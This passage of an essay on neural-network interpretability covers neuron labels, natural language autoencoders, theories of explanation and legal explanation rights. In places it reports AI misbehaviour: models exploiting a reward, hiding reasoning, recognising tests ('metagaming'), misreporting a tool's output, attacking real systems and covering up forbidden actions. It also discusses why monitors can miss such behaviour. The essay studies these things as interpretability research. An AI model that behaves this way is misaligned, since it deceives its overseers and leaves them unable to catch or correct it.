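A label can score well because it describes something that merely tends to occur with what the neuron detects. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 how misleading this can be. They studied BERT, a language model from 2018, and collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron in each of several bodies of text. The sentences from one body often had an obvious theme that would have made a good label, but for the same neuron, the sentences from another body could have a different and equally obvious theme. The researchers attributed this partly to the texts, because each collection covers only a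 narrow part of the sentences that English allows.

The same effect could explain the cat and car neuron. In a collection with many photographs of cats and cars, a V detector will look like a detector of cats and cars. Cammarata's new label could have the same fault, since a wider collection might show that the neuron detects something more general than a V. Researchers can reduce this risk by using varied collections and checking whether the label fits each one.

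*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested labels more thoroughly. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a larger open language model, before describing them. Using only a neuron's description, a model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

A high score against random text shows that a neuron's label has the right general subject, but not that it is specific enough. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado, but its label is "American states". The test uses 100 passages that activate the neuron and 100 random ones, four of which mention some other state. The label correctly predicts the neuron's response to all of the first 100 and 96 of the random ones, an accuracy of 98%. If the random passages are replaced with ones about Texas, Utah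 and other states, the accuracy falls to 50%.

Tigges and colleagues also ran more demanding tests in the same study. They ablated neurons, put back activity that a model had simulated from the descriptions, and undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is an impressive prediction because the text was new, but the test can't show what a description omits. One of their neurons responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and text written to match "Colorado" would not reveal the second response. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

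A label of this kind describes what activates a neuron, but a neuron can also be described by its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely, both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate the neuron come from two unrelated subjects, but it has one simple effect on the output, which its automatic label didn't mention.

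Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is encouraging for interpreting individual neurons, but it doesn't show that a neuron has the same meaning everywhere. A neuron could add "John" in one text and something unrelated in another without ever contributing both at once.

Even if every neuron were labelled perfectly, an explanation could still involve a great many of them. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations among the neurons they varied, and the model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors) rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the loss within a 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons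 needed for each token rose about twentyfold. An explanation that lists the neurons involved therefore gets longer in a larger model, even though it covers a smaller share of them. Nanda's worry about combinations also becomes more serious, since many more combinations are possible.

### Translating activations into English and back

Another approach is to describe a whole activation pattern in sentences, without first dividing it into neurons or features. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, do this with two modified copies of the model under study. Šekrst and Geld explain the procedure:

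1. Researchers record the model's activation at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. They insert it into the first copy, the verbalizer, at a point where a word would normally enter. The verbalizer writes a description of four or five short fragments.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its errors smaller.

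Researchers measure success by the share of variance recovered:

share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation over the test data. The bars with a small 2 stand for the squared distance between two lists of numbers. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0. The earlier figure of 60% to 80% for three Claude models is this score as a percentage. At 70%, the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

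This goal doesn't require readable English, since the two copies could end up using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. They admit that the summaries are an inelegant stand-in for what the model is computing and may bias the descriptions.

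The researchers also report that the verbalizer invents details. Because it is a full language model, it can draw conclusions that go beyond the activation. Nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description. Readers can check its claims about the text against the text, but its claims about the model's processing are much harder to check. The researchers advise looking for themes that recur in many descriptions and confirming them by other methods.

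The method has nevertheless led to useful findings. Some early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in the wrong language, and the descriptions suggested that these models were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt implied it. The researchers followed this lead and found confirmation in faulty training data, where someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

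### Picking out a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld don't dispute that a description can be useful, but they argue that it can identify an activation without explaining it. They imagine a description which says that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would leave the score about the same.

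Fraser-Taliente's own measurements fit this objection. The researchers removed individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and recorded how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims, so a false claim can improve the reconstruction if it is close to the truth. Both trends were noisy. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, although a training goal that reliably favoured true claims should have reduced it. The researchers did not run this test on claims about what the model was doing, which are the claims people most want to rely on.

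An experiment with rhymes seems at first to answer the objection. Just before Claude wrote the second line of a couplet, it intended, according to the description, to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and used the difference between them to alter Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, so the words in the description evidently had some connection to what it did next.

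Šekrst and Geld reply that the new word merely picked out a different state, and that researchers learned what the state did only by altering the model and reading its output. They are right about where the evidence came from. If the verbalizer had written "this text is about rabbits", changing the word to "mouse" might have produced a similar difference between activations. Researchers could not have told from the reconstruction score whether the model was planning a word or keeping track of a topic.

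If the state recorded only a topic, altering it should often have put a mouse somewhere in the line, but not especially at the end. The model put "mouse" at the end, even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Anthropic's earlier experiments on the same couplet, which used features instead of descriptions, also changed the word at the end of the line. Together these results are good evidence for planning. The alteration succeeded about half the time, so other factors may also influence the last word, or the reconstructed activations may contain errors.

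Another of Fraser-Taliente's experiments is open to more interpretations. The researchers gave a model a simple task with a reward it could exploit, and a description of the model's activation said that even numbers were rewarded. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model's choices changed. They took this as evidence that the description had revealed the model's belief before it chose. Šekrst and Geld point out that the activation might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, since altering any of these would have had a similar effect. Researchers could test these possibilities by asking the altered model to use the same information for another task, such as advising another player. A representation of the rule should lead to good advice, but a tendency to avoid even numbers would not obviously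 do so.

Šekrst and Geld are most worried about using these descriptions to find out whether a model is deceiving people or knows that someone is testing it. Descriptions of rhymes are easy to confirm by other means, but there may be no other way to confirm a description of a hidden aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often when prompts came from tests and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This shows that some state responds to the difference, but that state could just as well be a response to artificial wording or the format of a typical test as a belief about being tested.

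Researchers could reduce that uncertainty by writing artificially worded prompts that are plainly not tests and naturally worded prompts that are, then checking whether the state follows the wording or the presence of a test. This would rule out the two alternatives that Šekrst and Geld mention, though not every alternative. Šekrst and Geld propose printing claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and marking the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. The reconstructor makes such interventions easier, because anyone can edit a claim and have the reconstructor turn the edit into a change to try on the model. If editing a claim hardly alters the reconstruction, the reconstruction's score did not support that claim.

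Psychologists have a similar problem with people's reports about themselves. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Many didn't notice, and gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. The experimenters could tell something was wrong with these explanations because they had a record of the original choice. An AI auditor with a natural language autoencoder has found a hidden aim that researchers planted in a model. Planting the aim gave the researchers a comparable record, but nobody has one for a model in ordinary use.

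Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text doesn't always show how they reached the answer. In experiments from 2023 that Šekrst and Geld cite, researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Fraser-Taliente's group has since provided evidence from inside the network. An attribution graph confirmed that a Claude model had misreported a tool's output because it was repeating its own earlier answer. The group also found signs in models' activations that they recognised tests, even when they had written nothing about it. Written reasoning can still contribute to the answer, since a model that solves a long problem has to keep intermediate results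 somewhere and can reread them in its own text. The text may therefore record some of the steps, but a consideration the model didn't mention may still have affected the answer.

### Concepts that people don't have

All these methods assume that a network's workings can be put into human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that when a network generalises, meaning it does well on inputs it didn't see in training, people can understand its algorithms. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism and think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if the principle is true.

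Restricting the conjecture to networks that generalise makes it more plausible, because such networks have probably found regularities in the world, and people are good at understanding those. But a regularity can be real and still too complicated for anyone to follow. A network might also rely on a million small regularities that are each easy to understand but can't be summarised briefly. Calling the conjecture a condition for success also seems too strong, unless success means understanding everything. Researchers who understood how a network handled some tasks but not others would still have learned something worth knowing.

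Sceptics have long doubted that so much will be understandable. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a sympathetic response to Cammarata's essay, quotes Olah's remark that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". In a discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the essay's author separates two claims that people often confuse, that a network works mainly by manipulating features and that people can understand those features. The first could be true even if the features were very hard to understand. Extracting features therefore isn't a reason for optimism about explaining networks until people can say what the features are and use that knowledge.

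A concept can seem stranger than it is because it has no name. Cammarata found a neuron for the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but most readers will recognise it at once. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a harder, hypothetical case, in which a model tracks the entropy of a physical system and the researcher examining it has never studied thermodynamics. Examples alone might look like an odd mixture to the researcher, though a physicist would quickly recognise the pattern. The researcher could learn the missing concept by taking a course.

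Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), tried to teach people concepts that perhaps nobody had, unlike entropy, which some people already understand and could teach. They took these concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. They looked for patterns in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones it had considered. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that illustrated it, and if the pattern fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

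In the human experiment, four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without a definition of each one. This counts against treating a missing label as proof that people cannot grasp a concept. The new positions also tested whether the grandmasters could draw the right conclusion in similar cases, an ability that Hills includes in understanding. Merely memorising AlphaZero's solutions would not have helped a player in those positions.

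But only four grandmasters took part, and all of them studied the solutions. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from a general sense of the moves AlphaZero tends to play. A comparison group of equally strong players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would help to show how much came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues also made success more likely by discarding any concept that the weaker program couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw the concepts they were most likely to find too hard.

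## Does the standard depend on who asks and why?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions wanted to play better chess, and examples were enough for that. The same examples would not have helped an engineer repair the program, because they don't show which activations to change. Philosophers disagree about whether such differences in purpose affect only how people should present an explanation, or also what counts as one.

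### Questions and their contexts

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as a combination of three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, which contains P and the alternatives, or foils, that the questioner has in mind. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of consideration counts as a reason. "P, rather than the rest of X, because A" is a true answer if P is true, the foils are false, A is true, and A bears R to P and X. The questioner usually states only P, and the context supplies X and R.

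Suppose a bank's network refuses Ana's loan application, and she asks why it refused the application rather than approving it. If R picks out facts about her application, the answer may be that she has missed payments. If R picks out facts about training, the answer may be that most people with missed payments in the training data failed to repay. The topic and the contrast are the same in both cases, and both answers can be true.

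Van Fraassen also used relevance to respond to the flagpole problem. In his story, a visitor asks why a tower is so tall that its shadow covers the terrace. A housekeeper says that the builder killed a woman he loved and vowed that the shadow would reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. Van Fraassen concludes that in this context the shadow's length explains the tower's height. An obvious reply is that the builder's intention, which preceded the shadow, explains the height.

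Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a more serious objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). The account places no limits on R, so any truth can explain any other. Their example is an astrological explanation of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year. If R relates the positions of the stars and planets at a person's birth to the date of their death, and A accurately describes those positions for Kennedy, then A meets every condition for an answer.

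Van Fraassen said that a scientific explanation may cite only factors that science treats as relevant, and that context selects among these. This rules out astrology, but we still need an account of what makes a factor scientifically relevant. Hempel, Salmon and Woodward were all trying to provide one, so an appeal to context can't replace their theories.

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), Peter Achinstein starts from the act of explaining, in which a speaker tries to make something understandable to an audience by letting them know a correct answer. He holds that an explanation's correctness doesn't depend on who hears it, but that how good it is depends on what the audience already knows and what kind of answer would be useful to them. If the bank sent Ana a printout of every step in the network's calculation, the printout would be a correct explanation but a bad one for her.

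This suggests a moderate position, in which context determines what is being asked but the answer still depends on the facts. David Lewis defended a version of it in *Causal Explanation* (1986). He held that explaining an event means giving someone information about its causal history, which is always enormous. The listener's interests affect which part to mention, but not what the history contains. Hempel's view allows something similar. On one interpretation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded the remark about the knee and the inkwell as an explanation sketch, which supplies part of a complete explanation. On the moderate position, people may ask how the planets influenced the date of Kennedy's death, but the correct answer is that the planets had no influence on it.

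The moderate position seems right but incomplete for neural networks. Even when the question is precise, the facts don't determine how large an error is acceptable or how many inputs the explanation has to cover. People have to decide both based on how they will use the explanation and the consequences of a mistake.

### Four people who need explanations

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), argues that people need explanations of institutions' decisions in order to look after their own interests. Ana may want to correct a wrong figure, argue that the bank has treated her unfairly, or improve her chances next time. A few reasons are enough for these purposes, provided they include the ones that decided her case. The worst error would be to give her a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. She might spend a year paying off a credit card debt that hadn't affected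 it, and she couldn't detect the mistake because she can't run the model herself.

An engineer who has to fix a fault needs a cause that someone can change. Anthropic's researchers found such a cause when they traced Claude's replies in the wrong language to badly translated training data. An engineer can tolerate wrong guesses because they can usually make a change, run the model again and see whether the fault is gone. Shanklin and colleagues note that an unfaithful explanation can send a developer after the wrong cause, but this often only wastes time. A repair that stops the fault from appearing in the test cases but leaves it elsewhere is worse, because the engineer will stop looking.

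Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system that would let experts in fields other than engineering ask about a model's behaviour, receive explanations in terms of their own expertise, and order corrections without knowing how the model works. A doctor using this system would depend more on the explanation than an engineer would, because the doctor would be less able to tell whether a correction had damaged something else.

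A scientist who studies a model to learn about the world needs a hypothesis to test outside the model. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) describes how Goodfire studied a model of epigenetic data (chemical changes that affect how genes work) and identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease, measurable signs that could help to detect it. The explanation could ignore nearly everything else the model did. It could even be wrong about the model, as long as the biomarkers worked in new patients. The most serious error would be to mistake an accident of the data for a fact about the disease, for example if one clinic had supplied most of the patients' samples and stored them differently.

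An evaluator who must say whether a system is safe has the hardest task, because the answer has to cover situations that nobody has tried. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, so its researchers rely on more limited tests and observations. The most serious error is to declare a dangerous system safe, because people tend to stop investigating after that. A false alarm can also do harm, but it usually leads to further investigation.

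### Finding one cause and ruling out the rest

Suppose a model sometimes deletes users' files without permission, and an engineer finds a feature that causes this. When the engineer suppresses the feature, the deletions in the reported cases stop. The explanation is true and is enough for the engineer's purpose, even if it covers only a small part of the model.

The evaluator needs to know that no other part of the model will cause deletions. Finding a second or third true cause doesn't establish this unless there is a reason to think the list is complete. An incomplete list can mislead. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads took over when researchers ablated the name movers. Those backups appeared immediately, but researchers could easily miss one that became active only on unusual requests.

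Testing the repaired model doesn't remove the problem. Suppose it handles 3,000 requests without a failure, and these are a random sample of the requests it will receive. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that receives 100 million requests a day would fail on 100,000 of them.

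Real tests are also not random samples of ordinary use, and models may detect the difference. OpenAI studied models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about how someone is assessing them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might have expected. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more informative for comparing models than for estimating how often a model would misbehave.

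An explanation of the model's internal workings could in principle reveal a mechanism that no test has triggered. But an evaluator who relies on such an explanation has to consider what the unexplained part of the model could do. Because dangerous behaviour is usually rare, an explanation that accounts for 99% of ordinary behaviour may still omit the mechanism that causes it. Compact proofs address this by using the worst case for everything unexplained, but so far they work only for small networks.

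### What the law requires

When a lender explains why it refused credit, American law requires the explanation to be faithful, even if a different reason would be more convincing. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that gives reasons can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official interpretation also requires the lender to disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

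The lender must accurately state which factors counted against the applicant, but the same interpretation doesn't require it to say how or why they did. A notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The interpretation also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The European Union's AI Act has separate provisions for the people a decision affects and for the authorities. Article 86 covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. As Mahale quotes the text amended in July 2026, the people affected may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". For the authorities, Annex IV requires a provider's technical documentation to include the "general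 logic" of the system and its algorithms, and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs.

The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 depends on the first group being classified as high-risk, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

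Article 86, like the American rule, seems to require the truth about which considerations mattered. The words "clear and meaningful" describe what the explanation should be like for its reader, and neither means "faithful", but a bank that named elements that played no part in its decision would not be explaining the main elements of that decision. The article doesn't obviously require anything about the network's internal steps. A bank might comply by telling Ana that a loan officer relied mainly on the network's score, and that the score was low because of missed payments.

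Annex IV is less definite. A provider could describe a network's general logic by stating its inputs, its design and what training optimised. People chose all of these and can report them accurately without understanding the trained network. Mahale reads more into Annex IV, and considers mechanistic interpretability the obvious source for this documentation. He argues that a circuit is worth filing only if a second competent analyst would file something compatible, a standard that his GPT-2 circuits failed. That is a sensible standard for evidence, but Annex IV doesn't include it. The Act does allow authorities to fine companies that answer their requests with incorrect or misleading information, so a provider that chose to file a circuit would have a reason to make sure it was right.

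An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may demand more. A phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It added that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be acceptable to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. It was asking for both faithfulness and clarity, and the explanation it suggested comes close to answering one of Woodward's what-if questions.

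### When reliability may be enough

Some philosophers think that people ask for explanations of AI systems too often. Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified confidence in a prediction or protection against discrimination, and that there are often other ways to achieve those ends. A good record of reliability can justify confidence. People can look for discrimination by examining the training data and comparing outcomes for different groups.

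Alex John London makes a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Careful trials showed that these drugs work, whereas plausible theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to adopt treatments that didn't help. London concludes that testing a diagnostic system's accuracy for a specific use is more important than explaining how it works.

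AI research already depends heavily on this kind of evidence. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes operational rigor, which ensures that systems perform reliably, from epistemic rigor, which produces scientific understanding. He thinks modern AI has advanced mainly through operational rigor. But without scientific understanding, researchers have difficulty telling when a result will carry over to new conditions. Most regularities in deep learning hold only in closely related settings, whereas the laws of physics apply far beyond the settings in which people discovered them.

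In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe models trained to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern.

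London could reply that his standard requires testing a system in the way doctors will use it, and that such a trial would have detected the extra deaths. That is true, but only after patients in the trial had died. Reading the rules revealed the danger before anyone had used them. Researchers often can't check a drug this way, but they can inspect a network before it is used on any patient.

Krishnan's argument also works better for some people than for others. A bank's record of accuracy gives Ana no way to check or contest the decision to refuse her. Comparing outcomes for different groups may show an evaluator that a model discriminates, but an engineer who has to correct it still needs to know the cause. Reliability is enough when failures are easy to see and no single failure does much harm, as with a program that sorts holiday photographs.

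In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that scientists' main obstacle to learning about the world from an opaque model is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. She contrasts two opaque networks, one that recognises skin cancer from photographs and one that supposedly recognises people's sexual orientation from their faces. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the first network can teach us much about its subject. There is no comparable evidence about faces and sexual orientation, and the second network may have picked up differences in grooming or in how people pose, so we can't learn much from it about sexual orientation.

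Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022) that this is true only for a weak kind of understanding. To use a network to explain why something happens, they argue, scientists need to understand the network better than they currently do. The skin cancer example supports them. Some of the researchers who worked on that network later reported that it seemed more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, presumably because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. Independent evidence about moles can show that photographs contain useful information about cancer, but not that this network uses it. Sullivan accepts that scientists need some high-level knowledge of how a model works, and knowing whether the model relies on the mole or the ruler seems to be part of that.

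### Useful methods or full understanding?

Researchers who study the insides of networks disagree in a similar way about their own work. Many hoped to take a network apart completely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how that hope faded in 2024 and 2025. Methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, different teams found different features in the same model, and using features for tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods.

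In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measure progress on proxy tasks that stand in for those problems. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to influence whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised tests. Adding a pattern to the model's activations had worked better than complicated methods.

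A commenter on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that this way of choosing problems steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and curiosity drives many discoveries. The history of the steam engine supports both sides. *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people knew steam engines worked long before they understood how, and that studying them gave rise to thermodynamics. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, quoted in SVDaily, uses the same example to argue that engineering is held back until the science exists.

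Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but that it now gives priority to research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more, and the team wants to monitor activations directly. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to each incident.

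These investigations are closer to the engineer's task than to the evaluator's, because investigators start with something that has already happened and look for its causes. A monitor is useful if it catches some bad behaviour that people would otherwise have missed. Neither investigating nor monitoring requires a complete account of the model, so the change of priorities makes sense even for someone who thinks full understanding is possible. But a monitor that raises no alarm doesn't show that the model is safe, because it may have missed something.

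Cammarata still hopes for full understanding. In passages quoted in *I Can See Everything*, he compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each piece you place limits where the others can go. He thinks understanding a whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. For example, "deception" may be a rough human label for several mechanisms that researchers will recognise only after studying the parts around them, so looking for deception directly could make their task harder.

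Cammarata calls the most optimistic part of his argument highly speculative, but the comparison with a jigsaw can be tested. One group of people could describe a neuron from its activations alone, while a second group also uses accurate descriptions of the neurons connected to it. Both groups would then predict the effect of ablating the neuron. If the comparison holds, the second group's advantage should grow as more of the surrounding network is described. If the advantage soon stops growing, a nearly complete map would be no easier to finish than a partial one.
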